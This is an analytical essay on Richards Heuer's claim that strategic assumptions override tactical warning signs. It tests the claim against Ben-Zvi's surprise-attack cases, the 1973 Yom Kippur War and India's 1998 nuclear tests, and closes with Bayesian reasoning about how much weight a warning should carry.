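# Heuer on why strategic assumptions override tactical warning signs

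## What did Heuer claim, and what does the claim rest on?

Intelligence analysts judging whether a foreign state will attack rely on a general view of when that state would go to war and on specific reports of what its troops, ships and leaders are doing. In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Richards Heuer (1999) wrote that when the reports contradict the general view, analysts tend to keep the view, and the attack surprises them. He took this finding from a comparison of five surprise attacks by the Israeli political scientist Abraham Ben-Zvi, and explained it with experiments on perception and judgment.

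Heuer joined the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) in 1951 and worked on its clandestine side until he moved to its analytical directorate in 1975. Between 1978 and 1986 he wrote articles that explained research in cognitive psychology in terms analysts could use. The CIA republished them as a book in 1999, with some editing, updating and new material.

### Assumptions and indicators

The claim takes up barely two paragraphs of chapter 6, in a discussion of when analysts should change their minds. Heuer defines tactical indicators as "specific reports of preparations or intent to initiate hostile action". He explains strategic assumptions only by example. One is the American belief in 1941 that Japan wished to avoid war at all costs because it recognised US military superiority. Another is the Israeli belief in 1973 that the Arab states would not attack until they had enough air power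 to control the skies. He adds a case of his own, the belief in 1998 that fear of US economic sanctions would keep India's new government from testing nuclear weapons.

A strategic assumption is a broad belief about whether, and under what conditions, an actor would take a step such as going to war. A tactical indicator is a specific report of preparations or intent to take that step. In an earlier article, *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception*, Heuer (1981) wrote that strategic assumptions rest on a large body of interrelated evidence and have usually lasted a long time. He added that the contrast between them and tactical indicators is very close to the contrast between existing beliefs and new information.

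The distinction comes from Ben-Zvi (1976), whose *Hindsight and Foresight* contrasts "strategic assumptions of possibilities" with "tactical assumptions of actualities". The first are an observing state's beliefs, open or tacit, about the circumstances in which another state would strike. The second concern what the observing state thinks has already become real or is about to. Both are assumptions, and even tactical evidence usually needs interpretation. A photograph of tanks near a border, for example, becomes an indicator of attack only when somebody reads it as one. Heuer changed the second category to "indicators", which makes the conflict look like a simple one between belief and evidence.

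Heuer reports Ben-Zvi's finding that governments saw an immediate threat and took precautions whenever their strategic assumptions and the specific reports both pointed to an attack. In the five cases where the two diverged, the strategic assumptions "always prevailed", and nobody reassessed them as the contradictory reports piled up.

### The five attacks

Ben-Zvi himself returned to two of the cases. Ben-Zvi (1980), in *Perception, Action and Reaction*, looked again at Pearl Harbor, and Ben-Zvi (1995), in *Perception, Misperception and Surprise in the Yom Kippur War*, revised part of his account of 1973. On the German invasion of the Soviet Union, Betts (1982), in *Surprise Attack*, describes what Stalin knew and believed. Jensen (2012), in *A Game of Chess and a Battle of Wits*, and Mastro (2012), in *The Great Divide*, deal with the border war between China and India. The beliefs and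 the warnings looked like this:

| Attack | Strategic assumption | One contrary indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Germany on the Soviet Union, June 1941 | Germany would hold off if the Soviet side avoided "provocative" defensive measures | Abundant warnings of German designs on Russia reached Stalin |
| Japan on Pearl Harbor, December 1941 | Japan was anxious to avoid war with the United States at all costs | Intercepted messages from Tokyo pointed to an offensive on the weekend of 30 November or 7 December |
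| China's intervention in Korea, late 1950 | China would not fight to keep American troops out of North Korea | In early October the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, warned through India's ambassador that China would intervene if they crossed the 38th parallel |
| China on India, October 1962 | China would answer small Indian posts in disputed territory with manoeuvre and not with war | Chinese troops took Thag La Ridge on 8 September, six weeks before the main attack |
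| Egypt and Syria on Israel, October 1973 | The Arab states would not attack before they could control the skies | Syria had 31 missile batteries covering the Golan Heights, against one in January |

All of these assumptions were plausible. Most credited the other side with a sensible reluctance to start a war it might lose. Ben-Zvi noted that in three of the cases the observers misjudged how much the other side wanted what it was fighting for. American officials compared Japanese and American military strength but missed Japan's readiness to take very large risks. Before China entered the Korean War, they overlooked that China cared more about keeping US troops out of the North than the United States cared about occupying it. Israeli leaders underestimated the risks the Arab states would take out of frustration.

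The Pearl Harbor case shows how well supported such an assumption can be. Henry Stimson, the US secretary of war, had a precedent for believing that economic pressure would restrain Japan. In his telling, an American embargo in 1919 had made Japan pull its troops out of Siberia within two months. When John Emmerson, a junior officer at the Tokyo embassy, warned that Japan might attack out of desperation, the State Department adviser Stanley Hornbeck challenged him to name one nation in history that had done so. That was a fair question about nations in general, but it was little help in predicting what Japan would do that winter.

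Ben-Zvi then follows Stimson to the summer of 1945. He argues that the shock of Pearl Harbor had reversed Stimson's belief, and that Stimson now expected the Japanese to fight on fanatically, perhaps until late 1946. Early in July, American codebreakers read messages showing that the emperor wanted Soviet help in ending the war, but Stimson attached little importance to them. This is effectively a sixth case, in which the discounted sign pointed towards peace. The habit Ben-Zvi describes is therefore wider than complacency about attack, since a government that expects the worst can disregard contrary reports just as firmly.

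### Why analysts keep the assumption

Heuer begins with what he calls a mind-set, the beliefs and expectations through which an analyst interprets new information. Strategic assumptions are part of it. In chapters 4 to 6 of his book, and through some experiments in chapter 2, he describes how a mind-set persists despite reports that contradict it.

In Heuer's account, reports about another government's intentions are usually incomplete and ambiguous, so analysts fill the gaps from general knowledge of how states and rulers behave. When they lack that knowledge too, they tend to assume that the other government will act as their own would, which Heuer calls mirror-imaging. For example, in 1977 US agencies had evidence of what appeared to be a South African nuclear test site. Many officials, especially those who knew least about South Africa, tended to dismiss it on the grounds that South Africa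 had no enemy on whom it could effectively use such a weapon.

Each later report then goes to someone who already has an explanation. People overlook information that conflicts with their existing picture, misperceive it, or find a reason why it fits. Heuer stresses that this is largely unconscious and never deliberate. Military warnings are easy to explain away because many items on a standard list of attack indicators fit a bluff meant to exert diplomatic pressure as well as they fit an attack. In late 1941, several officials in Washington accepted that Japan was about to strike, but they expected it to hit a British, Dutch or French possession. They could therefore take the intercepted messages seriously and still believe that Japan would not dare attack the United States.

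Reports also arrive in small pieces. The US intelligence community's review of its work before the 1973 war found that analysts compared each day's material with the previous day's and never reviewed the accumulated evidence as a whole. No single item was enough to change anyone's mind. Analysts who do eventually change their minds get little help from the earlier reports, because people seldom reassess what they once dismissed as unimportant.

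People also don't search much for evidence that would refute their assumptions. Heuer cites an experiment by the psychologist P. C. Wason, who gave 29 people the numbers 2, 4 and 6 and asked them to discover the rule behind them by proposing sequences of their own. The rule was any three ascending numbers. Most people guessed something narrower, such as ascending even numbers, and tested it only with sequences that fit their guess. Six of the 29 were right the first time they announced an answer.

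The result is that people need little information to form an impression and much more to give it up. In another experiment, psychologists projected badly blurred pictures of everyday things, such as a fire hydrant or a dog on grass, and slowly brought them into focus. People who started with a worse blur, or looked at the blur for longer, needed a clearer picture before they could recognise the object. Heuer infers that they formed a tentative idea early on and then fitted the improving picture to it. This is a difficulty for analysts, who are usually the first to look at a problem, when the evidence is at its worst.

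Heuer doubts that more reports would correct the error. His best-known evidence is a study of eight experienced horse-race handicappers, who predicted the results of 40 past races four times, with 5, 10, 20 and then 40 items of information about each horse. Their average accuracy stayed the same while their confidence rose steadily. The study is only loosely relevant to warning signs, because the extra items were more variables of the same general kind, not reports that contradicted the handicappers' first opinion. Heuer acknowledges that contradictory information can lower an analyst's confidence.

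Heuer's fullest worked example is the fall of the Shah of Iran. Specialists on Iran in the late 1970s relied on two general propositions that few people would have disputed. The first was that an authoritarian ruler will defend his position with force if necessary, and the second was that popular agitation cannot overthrow such a ruler while effective military and security forces fully support him. The evidence about the Shah's own strength and his willingness to crack down was ambiguous, so specialists judged him largely by what they believed about rulers of his type. Anyone who accepted both propositions would have needed far more evidence, and far clearer evidence, to conclude that he would fall than to keep expecting him to survive. Many specialists held to that expectation for several months after what looks in retrospect like strong contrary evidence had built up.

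Heuer adds in a note that both propositions still seemed valid to him afterwards. Perhaps the Shah was not really the kind of authoritarian ruler they describe, or perhaps they hold only under further, unstated conditions. Or perhaps they are right most of the time and Iran was an exception. In that case, a better theory of authoritarian rule would not have helped, and the specialists could have learned that they were wrong only from the reports coming out of Iran.

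Heuer warned in 1981 that laboratory results may not carry over to real analysis, and that it is difficult to show that any particular historical misjudgment came mainly from these tendencies. In support, he could offer only the broad agreement of experienced analysts in his training courses and a few informal classroom repetitions of the experiments. This evidence makes the mechanism plausible but does not show that it caused Pearl Harbor.

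Heuer did have one larger set of cases, Barton Whaley's study of 68 instances of strategic surprise or deception between 1914 and 1968. Whaley found more or less specific warnings in every one. Deception succeeded in 91 percent of the cases where somebody tried it, and 79 percent of the cases exploited what the victim already believed. Whaley also found ten occasions on which detailed military plans had reached the enemy before an intended attack. The enemy believed all five sets that were fake and rejected four of the five genuine sets as fakes. Ten is a small number, but a copy of the attacker's real plan is about as good as a tactical indicator can get.

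### What Heuer recommended

Heuer thought it neither possible nor desirable for analysts to rid themselves of assumptions. A mind-set, he writes, "is neither good nor bad. It is unavoidable", because nobody could cope with the volume of incoming material without some idea of what to expect and what matters. Much of an expert's skill also lies in this mind-set. Chess masters who look at a position from a real game for five to ten seconds can put almost every piece back in its place, while ordinary players manage about six. When the pieces are placed at random, the masters do no better than anyone else, because their advantage comes from a store of familiar patterns. Analysts have a similar store, which lets them finish their work on time and serves them well between major turning points.

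But the rules of world politics can change, unlike those of chess. Before German reunification, some of the CIA's Germany specialists needed prodding from supervisors who knew less about the country before they accepted that the changes under way were real.

Heuer reports Ben-Zvi's conclusion that when tactical indicators contradict an assumption, the indicators should carry more weight in decisions. Heuer himself says that, at a minimum, such a contradiction "should trigger a higher level of intelligence alert", since it may mean that a bigger surprise is on the way. This minimum asks for much less than Ben-Zvi's conclusion does, because giving an indicator more weight changes the forecast, while an analyst can raise the alert and still think an attack unlikely. Heuer does not specify what the higher alert should consist of.

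The 1981 article suggests why Heuer stopped there. He wrote that Ben-Zvi's advice might be appropriate, and he agreed that people err most often by rejecting discordant information too quickly. But Ben-Zvi had studied only failures, and Heuer saw no way to know beforehand, in any single case, whether to revise an estimate or keep it. The 1999 passage omits that reservation but keeps the modest recommendation it led to.

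Near this passage, Heuer gives related advice. Analysts should record events that surprise them, however small, because one is easy to explain away but a series may be the first clue that their understanding of the situation is wrong. They should also identify the few assumptions a judgment depends on, and ask what could make each one out of date and how they know this has not already happened. Heuer warns that if analysts can think of nothing that would change their minds, their mind-set may be so entrenched that they cannot see the conflicting evidence.

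## What happened before the 1973 war and India's 1998 tests?

### Israel's Concept and the signs against it

Israel's assumption in 1973 included a stated condition under which it would stop being true, which Heuer would later ask for. Analysts at AMAN, Israel's Directorate of Military Intelligence, believed that Egypt would not start a war until it could offset the Israeli air force and strike deep inside Israel. Egypt needed advanced strike aircraft or surface-to-surface missiles from the Soviet bloc to do that. The analysts also believed that Syria would not fight without Egypt. Israelis later called this belief the Concept. In practice, it led the analysts to rule out a general war before about 1975.

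The Concept was a reasonable belief in 1972. Israel had good reports on the thinking of Egypt's general staff, which argued that even a limited ground operation without adequate air defence could turn into a disastrous defeat and doubted that the army could absorb modern Soviet weapons. In July 1972 President Anwar Sadat expelled some 20,000 Soviet advisers, which Israeli planners took as a further sign of weakness. War scares, including one in the spring of 1973 that put Israel on alert, passed without an Egyptian attack.

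Ben-Zvi traces how this picture became outdated. Soviet arms deliveries resumed in early 1973, and the Egyptian generals became more hopeful. They now planned to cross the Suez Canal and stop within range of their own anti-aircraft missiles, so they needed offensive air power much less. Sadat also wanted something more modest than military victory. According to Brookings' *The fog of certainty* (2017), he believed that holding some territory for a few days would be enough to make the superpowers step in and force negotiations.

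In late August 1973, Egypt received Scud missiles that could hit Israeli cities. This came very close to meeting the condition in AMAN's own theory, although receiving the missiles did not mean they were ready to fire. AMAN followed the new weapons closely and reported them in full, but did not change its estimate.

In the two weeks before the war, the signs of an attack became much more specific. Most of the dates below are Ben-Zvi's.

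| Date (1973) | Indicator | How Israelis read it |
|---|---|---|
| 24–26 September | Syria masses tanks near the Golan Heights. It has 31 missile batteries covering the area, against one in January, and has put them at the front instead of around Damascus | The defence minister, Moshe Dayan, thinks the missiles are there to cover an advance. In AMAN's theory, Syria will not fight without Egypt |
| 25 September | King Hussein of Jordan, on a secret visit, warns the prime minister, Golda Meir, of an attack | The warning adds to Dayan's alarm. AMAN does not accept it as evidence of war |
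| 29 September | Egypt's exercise Tahrir 41 departs from routine, with manoeuvres by whole divisions, record stocks of ammunition and unusually good field communications | AMAN sees a large exercise, due to end on 7 October. Dayan accepts this |
| 1 October | Israeli posts on the canal see Egyptian troops clearing minefields, building roads and bringing up pontoon bridges | AMAN and Dayan still see an exercise |
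| 4 October | Soviet aircraft arrive to evacuate the families of Soviet advisers. Aerial photographs show an unprecedented build-up at the canal | Dayan gives up the exercise explanation. AMAN's director, Eli Zeira, cannot explain the evacuation but keeps his estimate |
| 5 or 6 October | The Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, learns that war will start on both fronts at sunset on 6 October | Meir and Dayan believe it |

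The last row has two dates because the sources disagree. Ben-Zvi writes that the Mossad's director, Zvi Zamir, obtained the warning early on 5 October and that the leaders heard it the same day, but later in the same article he has a conclusive warning arriving on the morning of 6 October. The later date is more likely, because Zamir met Ashraf Marwan, the Egyptian spy who supplied the warning, in London on the night before the war. It also fits the leaders' actions on the morning of the 6th, when they argued about calling up the reserves and Meir authorised a large-scale mobilisation less than five hours before the attack. The warning was still slightly wrong about the time of the attack, which began at about two in the afternoon.

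### Who still believed the Concept?

After the war the Israeli government set up a commission of inquiry under the chief justice, Shimon Agranat. Its explanation fits Heuer's claim. It found that AMAN had clung to the Concept, and that the country's leaders had little else to go on because AMAN had a monopoly on national assessments. The commission recommended removing two commanders and three senior intelligence officers, including Zeira, but spared Meir and Dayan.

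Zeira is the best evidence for this view. He testified that the Soviet evacuation had troubled him because he had no clear explanation for it, but he did not give up the Concept. AMAN's leadership stood by it in writing a few hours before the war.

The Israeli scholar Uri Bar-Joseph, who has worked extensively from primary sources, focuses on the personalities and psychology of the leaders of AMAN and the government. If those explain the failure, the Concept survived because a few people who controlled the official estimate kept believing it, and others in their posts might have read the same reports differently.

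Ben-Zvi later disagreed with part of his own earlier account. After Israel declassified the Agranat report, he used it to examine separately what the leaders thought the Arab states intended and what they thought the Arab armies could do. He now argued that the indicators had overridden the leaders' assumptions about Arab intentions. Dayan changed his mind about Syria within two days, between a briefing from the head of Northern Command on 24 September and his visit to the Golan. He still considered Syria the weaker side, but he thought it might seize a few Israeli settlements. In response, Israel laid mines, dug anti-tank ditches and increased its tanks on the Golan from 70 to 188 by 5 October. Dayan changed his mind about Egypt only on the evening of 4 October. By the next morning, in Ben-Zvi's account, all the leaders except Zeira had dropped the Concept completely.

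Israel's leaders still had a low opinion of the Arab armies. On the morning of 6 October, Dayan expected war that day and thought the regular army and the air force could hold both fronts while the reserves assembled. The chief of staff, David Elazar, wanted full mobilisation and an air strike on Syria before the attack. Dayan and Meir refused the strike because they wanted nobody to doubt who had started the war, and they expected waiting to do little military harm. They did not grasp that the new anti-aircraft missiles could stop the air force from helping much in the first days.

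Ben-Zvi also explains well why the belief about Arab intent changed while the belief about Arab military strength did not. The signs of intent, such as bridging equipment at the canal, were abrupt breaks with a familiar routine. But Arab military strength had grown in small steps, and each step was easy to reconcile with the existing belief.

Ben-Zvi's argument is convincing about Syria, because Israel moved tanks, but less so about Egypt. If Dayan was certain on 5 October of a war on two fronts, he had good reason to call up the reserves that day. His failure to press for a general call-up could mean that he was overconfident, as Ben-Zvi thinks, or that he still half believed that Egypt was only holding an exercise.

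*A Revisionist View of the Intelligence Failure of the Yom Kippur War*, by the journalist Amir Oren (2022), gives some support to Ben-Zvi. Oren argues that the Agranat Commission was strongly biased in favour of Meir and Dayan and wrongly portrayed them as wholly dependent on AMAN. In his view, the two leaders decided, three weeks before an election, that acting on the signs of war would be worse than doing nothing. If he is right about the bias, the passages in the commission's report that show Dayan expecting war deserve some trust, because they weaken the excuse the commission was making for him.

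Whether Heuer's phrase "always prevailed" is accurate therefore depends on whose beliefs are in question. It is accurate if the Agranat Commission was right. If Bar-Joseph's emphasis is right, it describes a few powerful people in 1973 better than it describes analysts in general. On Ben-Zvi's revised account, it is wrong about Dayan's view of Syria from 26 September and about nearly all the leaders by 5 October. A strategic belief did survive evidence against it, but that belief concerned Arab strength, and much of the evidence consisted of arms deliveries, which are not tactical indicators in Heuer's sense. The safest conclusion is that the Concept delayed recognition of the Egyptian threat until about two days before the war, and that AMAN's director believed it to the end. That was a disaster for Israel, but it does not justify "always". Heuer's book still gave the 1976 version four years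 after Ben-Zvi's revision.

Aharon Yariv, an earlier director of AMAN, had abandoned a similar assumption before the 1967 war. Brookings recounts that he at first believed Egypt was too busy with the civil war in Yemen to attack Israel and that its build-up was only a deterrent. Days before the war, he changed his assessment because of information about where Egypt had deployed its air force. Israel then attacked first, so nobody found out whether his new forecast was correct. Still, a tactical indicator had overturned a strategic assumption at the top of the same organisation six years before Zeira's failure.

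### India's nuclear tests

On the morning of 11 May 1998, the head of the US State Department's intelligence bureau learned from CNN that India had set off a nuclear device. Strobe Talbott, deputy secretary of state at the time of the test, recalls in Brookings' *The Lost Half Century* (2004) that when he called the CIA's deputy director for details, the deputy director had not heard about it.

Heuer attributes the surprise over India's 1998 tests to the belief that fear of American sanctions would restrain India's new government, a coalition under the Hindu nationalist Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP). The belief had a precedent. Late in 1995, American satellites detected preparations for a test at Pokhran, a site in the Rajasthan desert. Burr (2013) documents that the US ambassador, Frank Wisner, showed a satellite photograph to the Indian prime minister's principal secretary and warned that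 a test would backfire. President Clinton telephoned the prime minister, Narasimha Rao, and India did not test. According to *India blasts take U.S. intelligence by surprise* (1998), the CIA told Congress in 1997 that India had probably held back because a test would damage its foreign relations and efforts to attract investment.

The precedent was weaker than it looked because Rao was ambivalent about nuclear weapons and, in Burr's account, was never going to order a test. A State Department analyst wrote in January 1996 that it would be "vintage Rao" to let the scientists prepare a test without authorising one. Washington went on to assume that his successors would be as cautious as he was.

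The BJP's behaviour after the election of early 1998 made the mistake easier. Its manifesto had promised to "exercise the option to induct nuclear weapons". But on 18 March its leader, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, said there was "no time-frame", according to *After BJP Election Win, Leaders Soften Line on Nuclear Weapons* (Howard Diamond, 1998). *Learning to Think the Unthinkable* (Fair, 2005) dates the decision to test to 8 April. Six days later, Vajpayee told Bill Richardson, the US ambassador to the United Nations, in New Delhi that there was no need to worry. A CIA paper of 13 April on the new government's prospects barely mentioned the nuclear question and suggested that no change of policy was imminent, according to *U.S. Intelligence and the Indian Bomb* (Richelson, 2006).

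The director of central intelligence, George Tenet, gave a retired admiral, David Jeremiah, ten days to review the failure. At a news conference on 2 June, Jeremiah said that both intelligence and policy officials had assumed the BJP would behave like American politicians, who make promises in a platform and don't necessarily keep them in office. He said the officials could not see why anyone would give up economic advantages to conduct a test. Jeremiah recommended using outside experts to counter this "everybody thinks like us" mind-set. Heuer cites the finding, and the mind-set fits what he calls mirror-imaging.

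Mirror-imaging is only part of the explanation, because the Indian calculation had changed. Fair argues that many Indian scientists and officials expected the new treaty banning nuclear tests to make the consequences of testing much worse after a review conference in September 1999. India had lost little by waiting as long as it could test later. American officials whom Fair interviewed in early 1999 acknowledged that India had been agitated about the conference, but all of them played this down. The belief about sanctions, like the Concept, had fitted the facts better a few years earlier.

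Several warning signs reached Washington before the tests on 11 May. Vajpayee had asked Wisner in August 1996, "What if we start underground tests?", and the embassy reported that he and his party would favour a test. *India able to evade satellites* (John Diamond, 1998) reported that Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, wrote to Clinton on 2 April 1998 that India was pressing ahead with its nuclear policy. One Defense Department official told Fair that the US ambassador had warned that India might test within about a year. Some officials knew that India had kept its test site in a high state of readiness since 1995 or earlier.

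These were signs of a general willingness to test, but none of them indicated a test in May. The site's readiness even made detection harder, because after years of activity a little more did not stand out. Sharif, as the leader of India's main rival, also had an obvious interest in warning of a test.

India carefully hid the more specific signs. Indian officials had learned what American analysts looked for from the photograph Wisner had shown in 1995. According to *Denial and Deception in the Indian Nuclear Test* (Clark, 2021), crews worked at night and returned heavy equipment to its original parking place by dawn. They hid the shafts under netting and the cables under sand and plants. Scientists travelled in small groups under false names and wore military fatigues at the site. Even senior ministers did not know of the decision, so some officials who reassured the Americans may have believed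 what they were saying. Clark adds that India drew the satellites away by making a minor missile test on the east coast look like a bigger one, but Jeremiah thought this unlikely.

The one clear tactical indicator came too late, when a satellite recorded unmistakable preparations at midnight on Sunday, Washington time, about six hours before the explosions. The analysts responsible for India had seen nothing unusual earlier, so they were at home and looked at the pictures when they came in on Monday. CBS News' *How Did CIA Miss Nuclear Blasts?* takes this account from the *Washington Post*. Only one analyst had regularly covered the subject before the test. Jeremiah later had ten analysts review the older material for about five days, and they could piece together some things that might have suggested a test, though he conceded that this was easier in retrospect.

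On this evidence, the assumption mainly reduced the search for warning signs, though it did override some political ones, especially the BJP's own promise. No analyst in 1998 explained away a clear report of test preparations, as AMAN had explained away the bridges at the canal. Best (1998) writes in *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests* that American agencies watched Pokhran regularly but not constantly. This was partly because they were short of people and gave priority to hostile states elsewhere. Jeremiah divided the blame about equally between American failings and Indian secrecy.

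Fair's interviews suggest that the assumption mattered as well. Officials told her they had concentrated on India's missiles because they thought India was already deterred from testing a bomb. The US government had also run many exercises on how a conflict between India and Pakistan might escalate, but her interviewees knew of none on what to do if India tested. Ben-Zvi's advice to give tactical indicators more weight would have made little difference, since the analysts had almost none until that Sunday night. A higher alert after the BJP's victory, with someone on duty to look at the pictures, might have gained Washington six hours.

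## When should a warning sign outweigh an assumption?

Ben-Zvi chose five attacks that all came as surprises. In each case, somebody had trusted an assumption that turned out to be wrong, so we cannot tell from these cases how often trusting an assumption is right. We would also need cases in which similar reports came in, analysts kept their view, and nothing happened. Those are probably far more common, but few people study them. Heuer made this objection himself in 1981, and it applies equally to Whaley's 68 cases, which were all surprises or deceptions.

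In *Analysis, War, and Decision*, Betts (1978) repeats a story about a British Foreign Office researcher who served from 1903 to 1950. Worriers came to him year after year with predictions of war. He recalled, "I denied it each time. I was only wrong twice." His assumption was nearly always right, but the two misses were presumably the world wars.

### Alarming reports in quiet years

Many writers on intelligence assume that the signs of a coming disaster are always there beforehand. The political scientist James Wirtz called this the "First Law of Intelligence Failure". Kern, Gustafson and Hansen (2026), in *Leveraging data science to investigate intelligence failures*, tested it on two failures from 1979, the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the Iranian revolution. They used declassified US State Department cables from 1973 to 1979, and compared the run-up to each event with quieter years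 in the same country, up to the mid-1970s. After they removed duplicates and damaged texts, they had roughly 14,000 cables on Afghanistan and 31,000 on Iran.

A language model turned each cable into a list of 1,024 numbers, so that cables with similar meanings had similar numbers. The researchers then ran two tests. First, they looked for single cables that differed sharply from the others in the same 90 days, since a warning might stand out this way. They tried nine settings and kept only the cables that stood out under at least three. Second, they averaged each month's cables and looked for abrupt changes in the average or in the spread around it, which might help an analyst see a pattern not visible in any single cable.

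The unusual cables did not cluster before the crises, and were slightly more common in the first half of the period. In 1974 and 1975, for example, diplomats reported instability under Afghanistan's president, Mohammed Daoud, and growing Soviet influence over his army, but Daoud stayed in power until 1978. Student unrest reported in Iran in 1973 and 1976 also led to no crisis at the time. In the second test, there were more changes as the crises approached, especially in Afghanistan, but they were not exceptionally large.

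This does not prove that the warning signs were missing. The tests measured how unusual a cable was, and one of the strongest outliers concerned the trade in dried apricots. They could not separate tactical indicators from strategic ones, and they covered only diplomatic cables, not the military and secret reports that analysts also had. Kern and colleagues ran no significance tests, because nobody can say when a success became a failure. Still, the tests show, as Ben-Zvi's cases do not, that alarming reports also arrive in years when nothing happens. An analyst who had believed them all would have expected Daoud to fall about four years too early.

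Betts concluded in 1978 that intelligence failures are inevitable. The evidence is ambiguous, reforms wear off, and leaders often dismiss correct estimates. The usual remedies, such as planning for the worst case or appointing a devil's advocate, solve one problem and create another. He cites a US Senate committee's finding that policymakers' habit of relying on the latest raw reports, instead of finished analysis, contributed to an intelligence failure in the 1974 Cyprus crisis. Israel's AMAN had made the opposite mistake less than a year earlier. Always favouring the indicators would therefore cause its own failures, although "inevitable" does not mean that the number of failures is fixed.

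Counting failures also requires defining failure. Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the binary*, proposes grading warnings on three scales: whether the analysis was accurate and timely, whether the warning reached the right people, and whether those people were receptive to it. She applied these scales to British warnings about COVID-19, American warnings about Russian interference in the 2016 election, and the European Union's warnings before Russia annexed Crimea, and found that performance often differed between scales. The Mossad's last warning in October 1973 shows why separate scales are useful. It was nearly accurate, it reached Meir and Dayan, and they believed it, but it came too late to get the reserves to the front.

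### The false alarm of spring 1973

Before October 1973, Israel's leaders had seen several warnings of war come to nothing. In November 1972, Mossad sources reported that Sadat had ordered his army to open fire at the end of December, according to the Israel State Archives' *December 1972*. Zeira told Meir that the chance of an attempt to cross the canal was "close to zero", and Sadat did not attack.

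The next warnings were more serious. King Hussein and Ashraf Marwan both warned that Egypt would use a large canal-crossing exercise as cover for a real attack. Egypt had also received Mirage aircraft from Libya and Hunters from Iraq in April, which arguably met the Concept's condition about air power. On 24 April, according to minutes reported by The Jerusalem Post, Zeira told ministers about warnings that Egypt and Syria might start a war within the next month. But he added that "the likelihood that Egypt will open fire in May is very small" (quoted in Shalom, 2024).

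Dayan and Elazar still prepared for war, in an alert known as Blue-White. The government called up some reservists at great expense, and Egypt did not attack. According to QOSHE's *How onetime rising star Eli Zeira's successive miscalculations cost his country* (2025), insiders praised Zeira as the one general who had stayed calm, and neither Dayan nor Elazar readily challenged him again. Betts, citing the historian Michael Handel, writes that Elazar complained he could no longer argue effectively against the intelligence officers. Besides the Concept, the belief that Israel's army deterred Egypt and Syria also contributed to the army's lack of readiness that October, according to Shai's *Golda Meir*.

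Zeira's forecast was right for the wrong reasons. It emerged after the war that Sadat had intended to attack in May but postponed because his Syrian ally, Hafez Assad, wanted a few months to absorb new Soviet weapons. The Israelis took May as confirmation of the Concept, when they had narrowly escaped an attack. False alarms can also mislead because an attacker who sees the other side preparing may call off the attack, which makes an effective warning look mistaken.

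Israel's leaders also learned from the spring alert to trust a particular source. *Bringing Politics Back In*, an article mainly about Hamas's attack in 2023, describes a secret system of devices that AMAN could use to listen to senior officials in Cairo. In May the system had indicated that the exercise was not a cover for war. In October, Dayan twice asked Zeira whether it had picked anything up, and Zeira replied that the lines were "absolutely quiet". But Egypt had discovered one of the devices a few months earlier, so AMAN had restricted their use. Zeira had allowed only a brief test on 4 October and then had the system turned off, without telling Dayan, Meir or Elazar. Dayan took the silence as evidence of peace, but because the system was off, it would have been silent even if war was coming.

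### How much one report should count

Evidence has diagnostic value if it is more likely under one hypothesis than under another. The likelihood ratio measures this. If bridging equipment appears at a canal before nine out of ten attacks and during three out of ten exercises, its ratio is 3. A report with a ratio of 1, like the silence in October, should not change an analyst's judgment.

Bayes' rule shows how to combine such a report with an existing belief:

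odds of war after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

In an example with invented numbers, an analyst holds the strategic assumption that the chance of war is 2 percent, or odds of 1 to 49. Each indicator is three times as likely to appear before an attack as during an exercise.

| How the analyst treats the indicators | Odds of war | Probability of war |
|---|---|---|
| None has arrived | 1 to 49 | 2% |
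| Counts one | 3 to 49 | About 6% |
| Counts four independent ones (3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81) | 81 to 49 | About 62% |
| Explains each one away and returns to 2% before the next | At most 3 to 49 | Never above about 6% |
| Counts four that share one innocent cause and have a joint ratio of 5 | 5 to 49 | About 9% |

An analyst who explains away each warning report may never seem unreasonable. If a report raises the estimated chance of war from 2 to 6 percent, it is sensible to keep forecasting no war. The mistake is to start again from 2 percent the next morning, which is roughly what US analysts did before the 1973 war.

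The last row is the best defence of that analyst. An exercise explains troop movements, ammunition stocks and bridging equipment, so someone who has seen the first learns much less from the others. Egypt chose an exercise as its cover for this reason. But an Egyptian exercise gave Moscow no obvious reason to send aircraft to evacuate Soviet families. When a new report arrives, the most useful question is whether it would be expected if the accepted innocent explanation were true.

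How much evidence it takes to overturn an assumption also depends on how confident the analyst should have been at the start. If the initial probability of war is 2 percent, the indicators need a joint likelihood ratio above 49 to make war more likely than not, whereas a ratio just above 4 is enough if the initial probability is 20 percent. AMAN could therefore have erred in 1973 by underrating the signs at the canal, or by keeping a starting probability suited to 1972, before the Scuds arrived and the Egyptian generals changed their plan.

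An alert needs much less evidence than a forecast of war. Suppose an alert costs 1 unit and averts a loss of 20 units if war comes. It is then worthwhile whenever the chance of war is above 1 in 20, or 5 percent. In the illustration, a single indicator is enough to justify an alert, even though the analyst should still put the chance of war at only about 6 percent. This is one way to make Heuer's recommendation of a higher alert more specific.

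Israel's deputy chief of staff, Israel Tal, made the same argument to Elazar before the war. According to Jewish Virtual Library's *The Yom Kippur War*, Tal said that a needless call-up would waste money and inconvenience people during the holidays, but that failing to call up the reserves could lead to disaster. Elazar partly accepted this reasoning. Shmuel Even writes in INSS's *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War* that Elazar put the regular army on high alert and reinforced the front lines on 5 October, although Zeira still rated war extremely unlikely. The alert was not enough because Elazar, like Dayan, expected too much of the regular army.

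At odds of 3 to 49, about sixteen alerts will be false for every one that precedes an attack, and Elazar lost influence after a single false alert. If that damage raises the harm of an alert from 1 to 2, the threshold doubles to 10 percent and a single indicator no longer justifies an alert. This favours modest measures that can be repeated without embarrassing anybody, such as cancelling leave, keeping an analyst on duty over a weekend or leaving a listening system on. A general call-up should need more evidence.

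Nobody can look up the real ratios. Estimating them would require records of exercises and false alarms as well as attacks, so the objection to Ben-Zvi's cases applies here too.

### Does Heuer's own method help?

Heuer designed Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) to make analysts consider diagnostic value without calculating it. Analysts first list every reasonable hypothesis, preferably with colleagues who see the problem differently. Then they list the evidence, including their own assumptions and anything they would expect to see but haven't. They put the hypotheses across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, and work along each row, marking whether the item fits each hypothesis. They can drop any item that fits every hypothesis equally well.

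Next, the analysts work down the columns and try to disprove each hypothesis. Heuer argued that the most likely hypothesis is usually the one with the least evidence against it, which may not be the one with the most evidence for it. Finally, the analysts check how much the result depends on a few pieces of evidence, report the relative likelihood of all the hypotheses, and say what future events would change their judgment.

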